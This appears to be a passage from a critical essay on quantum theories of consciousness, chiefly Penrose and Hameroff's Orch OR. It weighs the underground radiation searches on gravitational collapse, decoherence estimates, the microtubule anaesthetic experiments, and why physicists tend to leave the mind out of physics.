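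Only the fourth step, from collapse to experience, is about experience itself. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations do. Penrose originally objected to AI because a computation could apparently run without any inner life, and the same seems true of a collapse.

Penrose partly agrees, conceding that objective reduction may not bring us much closer to understanding the mind in physical terms. He hopes that the finished theory will be as different from today's physics as Einstein's curved spacetime was from Newton's forces, and that the mind will then seem less foreign to it. This is close to Nagel's and Stoljar's suggestion that we don't yet know the relevant kind of physical fact. But so far the structure-and-dynamics argument would apply to everything in the theory, including the energy E_G and the time τ.

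Orch OR implies that consciousness occurs in microtubules at the moment of collapse, perhaps forty times a second. Anyone who accepts the hard problem will regard this as a psychophysical law added to a new theory of collapse. If true, the law would tell us which systems are conscious and when. But a psychophysical law could just as well link experience to the firing of neurons, which needs no new theory of gravity.

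## What do tests of gravitational collapse and quantum effects in the brain show?

Penrose and Hameroff's theory, Orch OR, claims that gravity collapses superpositions, that superpositions in the brain survive until it does, and that these collapses produce consciousness. Experimenters can test each claim separately, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, the Foundational Questions Institute announced a new analysis, based on an experiment with a germanium crystal under a mountain, under the headline *Collapsing a leading theory for the quantum origin of consciousness* (2022). The institute acknowledged only near the end of the announcement that the result did not rule out Penrose's own model of collapse.

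### Why collapse might produce radiation

Penrose and Diósi agree on how long a superposition should last, but only Diósi has equations for how it collapses. In his model, collapses happen everywhere all the time, even to particles that already have fairly definite positions, and give the particles tiny random kicks. Charged particles give off radiation when they accelerate, so all ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

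The amount of radiation depends on a length called R₀. If a nucleus were a point, its gravitational self-energy would be infinite and any superposition of two positions would collapse instantly. Theorists therefore have to treat its mass as smeared over a small region, and R₀ is the width of that region. In the energy range of the first dedicated search, the radiation at a frequency ω is proportional to

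(number of atoms) × N² / (R₀³ω)

where N is the number of protons in each nucleus. Halving R₀ makes the radiation eight times stronger. N is squared because the protons in a nucleus are so close together that they radiate as one object. A germanium nucleus, with 32 protons, gives off 1,024 times as much as a single proton.

Experimenters can treat R₀ as a free parameter and constrain it with data. Penrose instead suggested setting R₀ equal to the quantum spread of the nuclei in a material, which leaves nothing to adjust. For germanium cooled with liquid nitrogen, this spread is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

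### What the searches excluded

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where 1,400 metres of rock block nearly all cosmic rays. They ran a shielded germanium detector for about 62 days. In the energy range they analysed, they counted 576 events, and their simulation of known radioactivity predicted 506. With R₀ in metres, collapse should have added

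1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / R₀³

events. Penrose's value for R₀ gives about 144,000. Even if collapse caused all 70 of the unexplained events, R₀ would have to be about 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. The team's own statistical analysis put R₀ above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres with 95% probability, which is about eleven times Penrose's value.

Other detectors have since raised the limit. The strongest result comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector that contains several tonnes of liquid xenon. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched at lower energies, where an atom's electrons and protons partly cancel each other's radiation, and found no significant excess. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, convert the limits to a common scale:

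| Source | R₀ (metres) |
|---|---|
| Penrose's prescription for germanium | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Gran Sasso germanium detector | More than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Majorana Demonstrator (germanium) | More than 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| XENONnT (xenon) | More than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Diósi's model is still viable if R₀ is larger than this, but if R₀ is too large, collapse would be too slow to explain why we never see superpositions. Aprile and colleagues cite an estimate that R₀ must be below about 10⁻⁷ metres for an object a hundredth of a millimetre across to collapse before a human eye could notice. The largest value still allowed is therefore about 200 times the smallest.

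The XENONnT data also exclude, for the first time, the values that Ghirardi and two colleagues originally proposed for spontaneous collapse without gravity.

All these limits assume that the random kicks are equally strong at every frequency. If they are weaker at high frequencies, matter gives off fewer X-rays and gamma rays. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) calculates that the XENONnT data would then require only that R₀ exceed roughly 10⁻¹⁴ metres, which would allow Penrose's value again. Curceanu and colleagues reply that anyone who assumes weaker high-frequency kicks has to specify the noise exactly and check it against lower-frequency experiments.

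### Penrose's reply

In 2021, Donadi and colleagues concluded that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Curceanu and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, now say the experiment excluded only the combination of Diósi's equations with Penrose's value for R₀. They write that the formula for a superposition's lifetime "was not tested at all", because it doesn't by itself predict any radiation.

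Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, explains why he expects none. Suppose a body is in a superposition of two distant places, left and right, and collapses to the left. Because simultaneity depends on an observer's motion, some observers would find that the body had already disappeared from the right while it could still disappear from the left, leaving no body at all.

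Penrose avoids this absurdity by supposing that the collapse also determines the past. Once it has happened, the body has been on the left ever since the superposition began. Its path in what he calls "classical reality" is smooth, so the collapse gives matter no kick that would make it radiate or heat up. Both alternatives existed until the collapse, but only in a "quantum reality" that nobody can fully observe.

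This is consistent with the Gran Sasso result. But McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, notes that the proposal still lacks exact mathematical details, so physicists can't work out what other side effects to look for. They could test the lifetime formula directly, by putting something heavy into a superposition and timing its collapse. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. When Donadi and colleagues reviewed the field, the heaviest molecules that had shown interference were about a hundred billion times lighter than the mirror. Physicists had put some 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in diamond into a joint superposition, but only for about 10⁻¹² seconds.

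### More tubulin than a brain contains

Maaneli Derakhshani, Curceanu, Diósi and two colleagues worked out what the Gran Sasso limit would mean for Orch OR if collapse follows Diósi's equations. Hameroff and Penrose assume that each carbon nucleus moves by about its own width, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, in which case about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins are enough for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. But the limit implies that the mass of each nucleus is smeared over a region more than 20,000 times wider than the nucleus. Moving that smeared mass by about one nuclear width hardly changes where the mass is, so each nucleus contributes far less to the collapse.

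To make up the difference, about 10²³ tubulins would have to take part, but the whole brain has only about 10²⁰, according to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022). The team also considered a superposition in which whole tubulins are about 3 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart. That would need 10¹² tubulins, about as many as a thousand neurons contain. The team judged Orch OR "highly implausible" in both cases, at least with the simplest model of collapse.

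McQueen agrees that this version is refuted but points out that nobody had ever advocated it. If Penrose's own approach to collapse fails, Orch OR will need another, and the radiation searches have made Diósi's equations a poor candidate.

### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

Even if Penrose is right about gravity, decoherence may destroy superpositions in the brain long before gravity can collapse them. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and resting would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions move through its membrane, so in this superposition the ions are both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. Other ions and water molecules constantly collide with them, and a single collision is enough to reveal an ion's position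 and destroy the superposition.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a pulse of electric charge that is in two places along the tube at once. The nearest ion in the surrounding fluid feels a different force depending on where the pulse is, which destroys the superposition in a time of roughly

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, and ε₀ and k are constants of nature. The pulse consists of N charges of size q, and s is the distance between its two positions. With N at about 1,000 and s at 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, τ is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech are much slower, taking between a hundredth of a second and a second.

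Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, reply that this is not their model. In Orch OR the tubulins are in a superposition of shapes, and the nuclei move only by about their own width. That makes s ten million times smaller and τ ten million times longer. They also treat tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative ends, instead of a lump of charge. With these corrections they get a τ of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

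That is still at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues therefore suppose that energy from the cell's metabolism keeps the water around microtubules ordered, and that a gel of the protein actin helps to shield the microtubules. Under these conditions their estimate rises to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, but they did not measure the conditions in neurons.

They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, when one would expect the opposite. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that they were mistaken about the temperature regime.

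If collapse follows Diósi's equations, the two requirements conflict. A shift by the width of a nucleus protects the superposition from its surroundings but requires more tubulins than the brain has. A shift of 3 nanometres requires far fewer but makes s about a million times larger. By Hagan and colleagues' reasoning, τ would then fall below a billionth of a second. Under Penrose's assumptions about mass, the smaller shift is enough, so he only has to explain the gap between 10⁻⁴ seconds and 25 milliseconds.

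Tegmark also has an argument that doesn't depend on microtubules. If different experiences go with different patterns of firing, any quantum process behind them has to interact with neurons, and it will decohere as soon as it does. A supporter of Orch OR can answer that the neurons only need to respond after the superposition has collapsed, but the tubulins would then have to stay isolated from the neuron's electrical activity until the collapse. Henry Stapp's theory avoids the problem because it assumes strong decoherence and does not treat the brain as a quantum computer, as he explains in a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000).

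### Light from microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR often cite recent experiments on light as evidence that quantum effects survive in microtubules at room temperature. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in a network of microtubules could share a single excitation and emit light together (*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*). This effect, called superradiance, makes emission faster and more efficient.

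They also measured what share of the absorbed photons was re-emitted. The average was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 6.8% for single tubulins and 17.6% for assembled microtubules. If the tryptophans acted independently, assembling the tubulins should not raise the share, so the increase suggests that they cooperate. But as *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* points out, the team modelled the largest structures, such as the bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres, rather than measuring them.

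This is some evidence for a collective quantum effect in warm proteins, but not for the superpositions that Orch OR needs. Tryptophan normally gives off its light within nanoseconds, whereas a superposition of tubulin shapes would have to last millions of times longer. The effect also involves electrons excited by ultraviolet light, and there is very little ultraviolet light inside a skull. *What is quantum biology?* still calls it an open question whether quantum effects matter to living things over distances much greater than a few nanometres.

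Anaesthetics affect how energy moves between tryptophans. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, an earlier experiment found that the energy travelled an average of 6.6 nanometres in untreated microtubules, 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. All three distances are shorter than a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long. The experimenters suggested that the drugs change how the surrounding material screens electric forces, an ordinary effect of adding a chemical.

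### Eight rats

If consciousness depends on microtubules, drugs that act on microtubules should change how easily an animal loses consciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with eight male rats. They gave the rats the anesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. After several sessions, they injected epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules and reaches the brain, and ran more sessions.

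The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread) was 1.9, which is very large. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

The weakness is that every rat received the drug after its control sessions, so the rats might have been developing a tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed down, by 69 seconds over about 70 days. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the difference in the main group, based on an increase of 2.5 seconds a day for 16 days. But the confidence interval for that daily change is −10.5 to +14.5 seconds, and at the upper limit tolerance would add 232 seconds. Leaving out eight outlying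 sessions also lowers the confidence interval for the drug's effect to between 13 and 43 seconds. A group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a much better comparison.

Still, the effect may well be real. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a 2026 critical review, reports that another group has broadly replicated it with different drugs that act on microtubules. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory did the rat study, argues in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules. He combines this with Orch OR to explain evidence that perception comes in separate cycles.

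The inference from microtubules to quantum states is much weaker. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anaesthetic could disrupt transport along microtubules and so reduce signalling between cells. Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, using larvae that lacked a motor protein. This protein carries mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, along microtubules. The larvae were more sensitive than normal to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to dexmedetomidine, and about as sensitive to ketamine. So a change in ordinary transport can alter how an animal responds to anaesthetics.

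Isoflurane has other targets too. It interferes with mitochondria, which leaves nerve endings short of energy, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that changing a single amino acid in that receptor makes it insensitive to isoflurane and makes the mice resistant to the drug.

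Khan and colleagues say that their result favours Orch OR because quantum theories specifically predicted that microtubules would matter, while other theories of consciousness specify no molecular target. Orch OR deserves some credit for this risky prediction. But the result is hardly surprising even without Orch OR, because microtubules are part of a neuron's transport system, and interfering with that system could change the neuron's response to a drug.

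The 2026 review suggests a more specific test. Researchers would measure how strongly many different anaesthetics, at several doses, weaken quantum signals in microtubules, and compare this with how well each drug works on animals. So far, only computer models have shown such a match. Even a match in experiments would leave some doubt, because an anaesthetic's potency closely follows how well it dissolves in oil. Drugs that dissolve well in oil probably also get into the oily pockets of many other proteins.

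### Xenon and a quantum computer

A more puzzling result involves xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Khan and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were less effective than isotopes without it. Isotopes of an element have nearly identical chemistry, so an ordinary account of how xenon binds to proteins would not predict this difference.

Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose follow-up experiments in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. Hartmut Neven works at Google Quantum AI, and his co-authors include Christof Koch, Crick's former collaborator. They suggest that experience arises whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose thinks it arises when one collapses. One experiment would compare the effects of xenon isotopes on brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells. If the effects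 still differed, researchers would have a much simpler system than a mouse in which to look for the process that responds to spin.

But an organoid can't report an experience, so this would only test how xenon works. Spin also affects some chemical reactions, especially those involving unpaired electrons, even though consciousness plays no part in them.

Their most ambitious idea is to connect a human brain to a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience becomes richer. Entanglement alone could not make the person report anything new, because under ordinary quantum theory it can't carry a signal. The brain and the computer would have to keep interacting, and experimenters would need to compare the results with those from a connection that exchanged the same signals without preserving superpositions. If only the quantum connection changed what people reported, that would be striking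 evidence that quantum states in the brain affect experience, or at least reports of it.

### Quantum biology without new physics

None of these biological effects, if confirmed, would conflict with present quantum theory. Superradiance and the effects of nuclear spin both follow from it. If tubulins stayed in a superposition for 25 milliseconds, biologists would have to explain how a cell protects them, but the tubulins would still obey the Schrödinger equation. Neven and colleagues' conjecture adds a psychophysical law to quantum theory without changing the dynamics, because it requires only that superpositions form, which they already do.

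Orch OR needs new physics because it claims that gravity collapses superpositions, and a living brain is a bad place to test that claim. Experimenters would have to show that a superposition in a microtubule ended after the time ħ/E_G, and that none of the surrounding water, ions and proteins had ended it first. Testing the claim with an isolated mirror would be far easier. If the mirror's superposition collapsed after the predicted time, physicists would have to change quantum theory, but they would have learned nothing about whether collapses in neurons are conscious.

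## Why do most physicists leave the mind off their agenda?

Most of the physicists who answered *Nature*'s 2025 survey do not think a quantum observer has to be conscious. The journal contacted 15,582 researchers and received 1,101 replies, according to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025). SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* reports that only 9% said the observer must be conscious. Another 56% said an observer is needed but that an interaction with the macroscopic surroundings can count as one, and 28% said no observer is needed.

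If everyone answered that question, 9% is about 100 people. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the figure by less than two percentage points either way. But 93% of the researchers didn't reply, and those who find the subject pointless were probably the least likely to reply. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) suggests the survey may have undersampled them.

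Earlier polls show how much the results depend on who answers. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) polled 33 people at a conference in Austria, of whom 42% favoured Copenhagen and none favoured the pilot wave. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) put the same questions to 76 people at a conference in Germany, of whom 63% favoured the pilot wave and 4% Copenhagen. Norsen and Nelson concluded that such polls mainly reveal whom the organisers invited.

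Still, the Austrian poll and *Nature*'s point the same way on consciousness. In the Austrian poll, 55% said the observer matters for applying quantum theory but has no special physical role, and very few thought the observer has one, such as causing collapse.

Many physicists may never have considered the question. For *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016) wrote to 1,234 physicists of all kinds at eight universities. Most of the 149 who answered were unfamiliar with the measurement problem.

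*Nature*'s question also doesn't measure how many physicists expect consciousness to require new physics. Penrose expects it to, but he thinks collapse needs no observer, so he could have given the same answer as the 28%. A QBist could say that observers must be conscious and still expect no change to the dynamics.

Physicists are generally open to changing quantum theory, but they seem to have reasons other than consciousness. According to Gizmodo, 75% of respondents to *Nature*'s survey expect a more complete theory to replace quantum theory. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked physicists about ten of the biggest open questions in their subject and received 1,675 replies. The questions covered dark matter, black holes, quantum gravity and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but not consciousness.

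### Measurement without minds

Wigner brought in consciousness to end von Neumann's chain of observers. Several theories now either end the chain without a mind or don't need to end it. Norsen and Nelson, who ran a poll at a conference called "Quantum Theory Without Observers", report that most supporters of the pilot-wave theory like it because its laws don't refer to measurement, observation or information. Even the Copenhagen interpretation doesn't require a mind, and Schlosshauer and colleagues consider the belief that it does a misunderstanding.

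*Is it us?* (Freiberger, 2016) describes a measurement as simply an interaction between a system and a measuring device, so there is no need to ask whether a dog or a snail can make one. This doesn't explain why the device gives only one result, but neither would adding a conscious observer to the definition.

Chalmers and McQueen reply that the existence of alternatives is no reason to reject an interpretation, because by that standard physicists would have to reject all of them. In their view, critics have to say what is wrong with consciousness-based collapse and weigh that against its benefits. Chalmers and McQueen list several benefits: it takes the textbook collapse rule at face value, gives a non-arbitrary answer to what counts as a measurement, and guarantees that people's observations have definite results.

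The reply is fair, but the benefits are smaller than they look. Their own repaired model loses part of the last benefit, because it allows experiences to enter small superpositions. Spontaneous collapse theories also keep collapse, and they need only a law about particles. A theory in which consciousness causes collapse needs both a collapse law and a correct theory of consciousness, so it has two parts that could be wrong instead of one. That doesn't make it false, but physicists have good reason to try something else first.

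### A physics of digestion

Many physicists think consciousness is a subject for other scientists. The philosopher of physics David Wallace told Freiberger that a physics of consciousness makes no more sense to him than a physics of respiration or digestion. He thinks people treat consciousness as special because they find it hard to believe it could be a matter of how the brain is organized, and physics has shown that such intuitions are often wrong.

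*The Big Questions* (2015), a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, gives a more practical version of this advice. Someone who wants to understand the origin of consciousness should start with a tractable problem, such as how we perceive colour, and work up from there.

Kent, whom Freiberger also interviewed, thinks consciousness is different, because we could use a computer to predict everything a brain would do and still not know what the person was tasting or feeling. This repeats the old dispute over vitalism, but physicists don't have to settle it to choose what to work on. Kent considers consciousness a natural phenomenon and therefore a reasonable target for physics. But while neuroscientists who study colour vision know where to start, he says nobody has a convincing idea of where to start on consciousness.

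Some who stay away from the subject are not physicalists. In Scientific American's *World's Smartest Physicist Thinks Science Can't Crack Consciousness*, the string theorist Edward Witten expects biologists, and perhaps physicists, to explain much of how the conscious brain works. But he thinks it will remain a mystery why consciousness goes with those workings, and he finds it much easier to imagine understanding the Big Bang. He also considers it very unlikely that the laws of physics change in the brain. According to Closer To Truth, the astronomer Martin Rees also doubts whether humans can understand consciousness.

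Wallace sees no need for a special physics to explain consciousness, and Witten thinks it is a mystery that physics probably can't solve, so both would advise a graduate student to work on something else.

### Nothing to compare the equation with

A physicist normally tests a law by comparing its predictions with instrument readings. Testing Kent's imagined law, which assigns an experience C(S) to each physical state S, would require readings of both. Experimenters could in principle measure S, but no instrument measures C itself, so they have only what people say and do. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, notes that physicists have long avoided this difficulty by describing their evidence as pointer positions and marks on photographic plates.

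One answer is that scientists have overcome this kind of problem before. People built thermometers long before anyone knew what temperature was. They started from what felt hot or cold, found that mercury generally expanded more in what felt hotter, and then came to trust the mercury over their skin. Researchers could likewise start from what people report about their experiences, find the brain processes that go with those reports, and gradually come to trust the brain measurements over the reports.

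This may work for human beings, and it would be enough to reject a law predicting that people are most conscious under deep anaesthesia. But thermometer makers could check their instruments against melting ice, which gave the same reading every time. Nobody has a similar reference point for consciousness in anything other than humans. Two laws might make the same predictions for every adult who can speak but different ones for a two-unit circuit, and physicists could do precise quantum experiments only on the circuit.

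Theories in which consciousness causes collapse have the same problem. Experimenters can measure a loss of interference, but they would need independent evidence of which devices are conscious to attribute that loss to consciousness.

### Two mysteries, one solution?

Stephen Hawking, who worked with Penrose on black holes, wrote that he gets uneasy when theoretical physicists talk about consciousness. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) quotes Hawking's summary of Penrose's argument, that "consciousness is a mystery and quantum gravity is another mystery", so the two must be related. Kent, who is much more sympathetic to the project, likewise warns that physicists may be tempted to combine consciousness and measurement, as Wigner did, "to economise on the number of mysteries" without understanding either any better.

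This is an unfair summary of Penrose. He reached gravity by arguing from Gödel's theorem and the claim that known physics is computable, not just by pairing two puzzles. He told Nautilus that his disagreement with Hawking was really about quantum mechanics, and that people tend not to follow his argument because it is so roundabout. The better objection is that the first step of his argument fails, and that without it only the shared mystery connects gravity to the mind.

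Combining two mysteries has sometimes worked very well. In the 1860s, Maxwell calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, using only measurements of electricity and magnetism. The result matched the speed of light, though he hadn't used that speed in the calculation. This agreement was a good reason to think light is an electromagnetic wave.

Nobody has found a match like that between consciousness and collapse. Orch OR comes closest, since it connects the time a superposition lasts with brain waves at 40 hertz. But Penrose and Hameroff started from the 25-millisecond period of those waves and calculated how many tubulins would be needed. If biologists had independently counted the tubulins in a superposition and the formula had then given 25 milliseconds, physicists would have had to take notice.

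### Bad company

Some of the reluctance comes from the subject's popularity outside science. In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had helped to confirm general relativity, told a general audience that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff". The philosopher Susan Stebbing attacked him and James Jeans for such claims in a 1937 book. In the 1970s, popular books by Fritjof Capra and Gary Zukav linked quantum theory to Eastern religious traditions. Chalmers and McQueen suspect that physicists dislike the idea of mind-caused collapse partly because it is popular in unscientific circles.

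The association between quantum theory and mysticism has lasted. Nautilus describes a conference in Switzerland at which Penrose shared the programme with Capra, a Buddhist monk and an expert on ayahuasca. Penrose, an atheist, is bothered that New Age believers use quantum theory to support paranormal claims. Hameroff, his collaborator, talks openly about the possibility that the soul survives death. Radin (2025), in *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference*, gave optical devices to 47 people with experience in focusing their attention, as a new test of the idea he attributes to von Neumann and Wigner.

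Carroll, a physicist, writes in a blog post that he gets a lot of letters from cranks. They write about the nature of space, time and everything, and never have a new theory of how often the Higgs boson decays into four leptons.

A busy physicist can't check every claim about physics and consciousness, and most have been bad, so the subject's poor reputation is a reasonable guide to which ones to read. But that reputation isn't evidence against any theory of consciousness, and it also puts off people who would do the work carefully, which helps keep the standard low.

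Physicists have misjudged a subject in this way before. Sivasundaram and Nielsen recall that work on the foundations of quantum mechanics would once have doomed a physicist's career. Bell proved his theorem in those years while employed as a particle physicist. The subject became respectable largely because he had given experimenters an inequality to test and quantum information later made some of this work useful. Anyone who wants consciousness to become a respectable subject in physics probably has to start with a calculation that other physicists can check.

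### How two objections lean on each other

Physicists often reject mind-caused collapse because it seems to require dualism. Chalmers and McQueen quote a typical remark by the philosopher Peter Lewis, who calls non-physical minds "mysterious at best". Philosophers often reject dualism because of causal closure, the claim that physics leaves no gap for a non-physical mind to fill. But the collapse of the wave function looks like such a gap, at least to anyone who believes in collapse and doesn't know what causes it.

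So physicists and philosophers each rely on an objection from the other's field. Chalmers and McQueen point out that neither objection works against someone who accepts both dualism and mind-caused collapse, because that person already denies that the physical world is causally closed and proposes that closure fails at collapse.

They seem to be right about this. If two suspects each say they spent the evening with the other, their alibis are worth very little. But that doesn't show that either committed the crime, and there may be other evidence.

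Both physicists and philosophers have reasons to leave the mind out of physics that don't assume it is physical. A physicist with no objection to dualism can still point to the Zeno problem and the lack of a settled equation. A philosopher can defend closure with the experiments behind the Core Theory, which did not assume that minds are physical. The gap is also narrow, since a mind that causes collapse but obeys the Born rule can't change the odds of anything the body does.

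Another weakness of the physicists' objection is that mind-caused collapse doesn't have to be dualist. A materialist can say, as in Okon and Sebastián's model, that consciousness is a complicated physical property that causes collapse.

### Observers without the hard problem

Ismael thinks physicists are right to avoid the mind-body problem but should not ignore the mind itself. She describes their usual reaction to talk of experience as a kind of horror. They fear that physics would never progress if it had to wait for philosophers to agree about consciousness. But all evidence for physical theories reaches us through somebody's experience, so physicists eventually need an account of how observers fit into the world those theories describe.

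Some questions in physics already require an account of the mind. In relativity there is no universal present, yet time seems to us to pass. In some approaches to quantum gravity, space doesn't exist at the most basic level, yet we seem to see things spread out in it. A physicist who proposes such a theory has to explain how creatures in that world would come to have the impressions we have.

Ismael suggests treating an observer as a physical system that gathers information and uses it to act. She compares the mind to software. A file in a word processor may have no fixed place in the computer's memory, and someone who inspected the computer's millions of switches would find nothing that looked like editing a document, but nobody concludes from this that word processors need new physics. Similarly, a physicist can use the high-level description of an observer to explain how observation works,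 and leave the details of the brain to others.

This leaves out the question of why any of it feels like something, which Ismael argues physicists can safely ignore. If consciousness makes no difference to how matter moves, it is irrelevant to physics, even if it is what she calls "magic fairy dust" that lights up certain processes from the inside. If it does make a difference, physicists can detect it by its effects and describe it by what it does, as they do with everything else. For example, she argues that if minds caused collapse, physicists could use collapse to test for consciousness, and consciousness would become one more quantity in physics.

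She goes too far when she says this would solve the hard problem. Physicists would learn which systems are conscious, but not why.

Her conclusion that physics doesn't need to solve it is much stronger, though it depends on what one expects from physics. Kent thinks the goal of physics is to find simpler descriptions of natural phenomena, and he counts consciousness as one of them. On that view, a law connecting brain states with experiences would belong in physics even if it made no difference to the motion of any particle.

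Her argument also leaves open whether physicists should look for an effect of consciousness or wait until they stumble on one. Kent and Smolin think it is worth looking. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Scott Aaronson says that, unlike most of his friends and colleagues, he finds consciousness mysterious, and that it is at least worth asking whether quantum mechanics or thermodynamics could help explain it. He agrees with Penrose about the questions, though not about the answers. He compares our position to that of people who wondered about life before Darwin, whose solution required no new physics.

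The cosmologist Andrei Linde, one of the founders of the theory of cosmic inflation, has gone further and asked whether consciousness might have its own degrees of freedom, as spacetime does. Before Einstein, physicists treated space and time as a fixed background against which matter moved. In general relativity, gravitational waves can cross empty space, so spacetime can change even where there is no matter. Linde wonders whether physics is missing something similar when it treats consciousness as a mere by-product of matter.

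Einstein was trying to make gravity consistent with relativity, and gravitational waves followed from his equations. He didn't find them by asking what physics had left out, so the comparison is weaker than it first appears.
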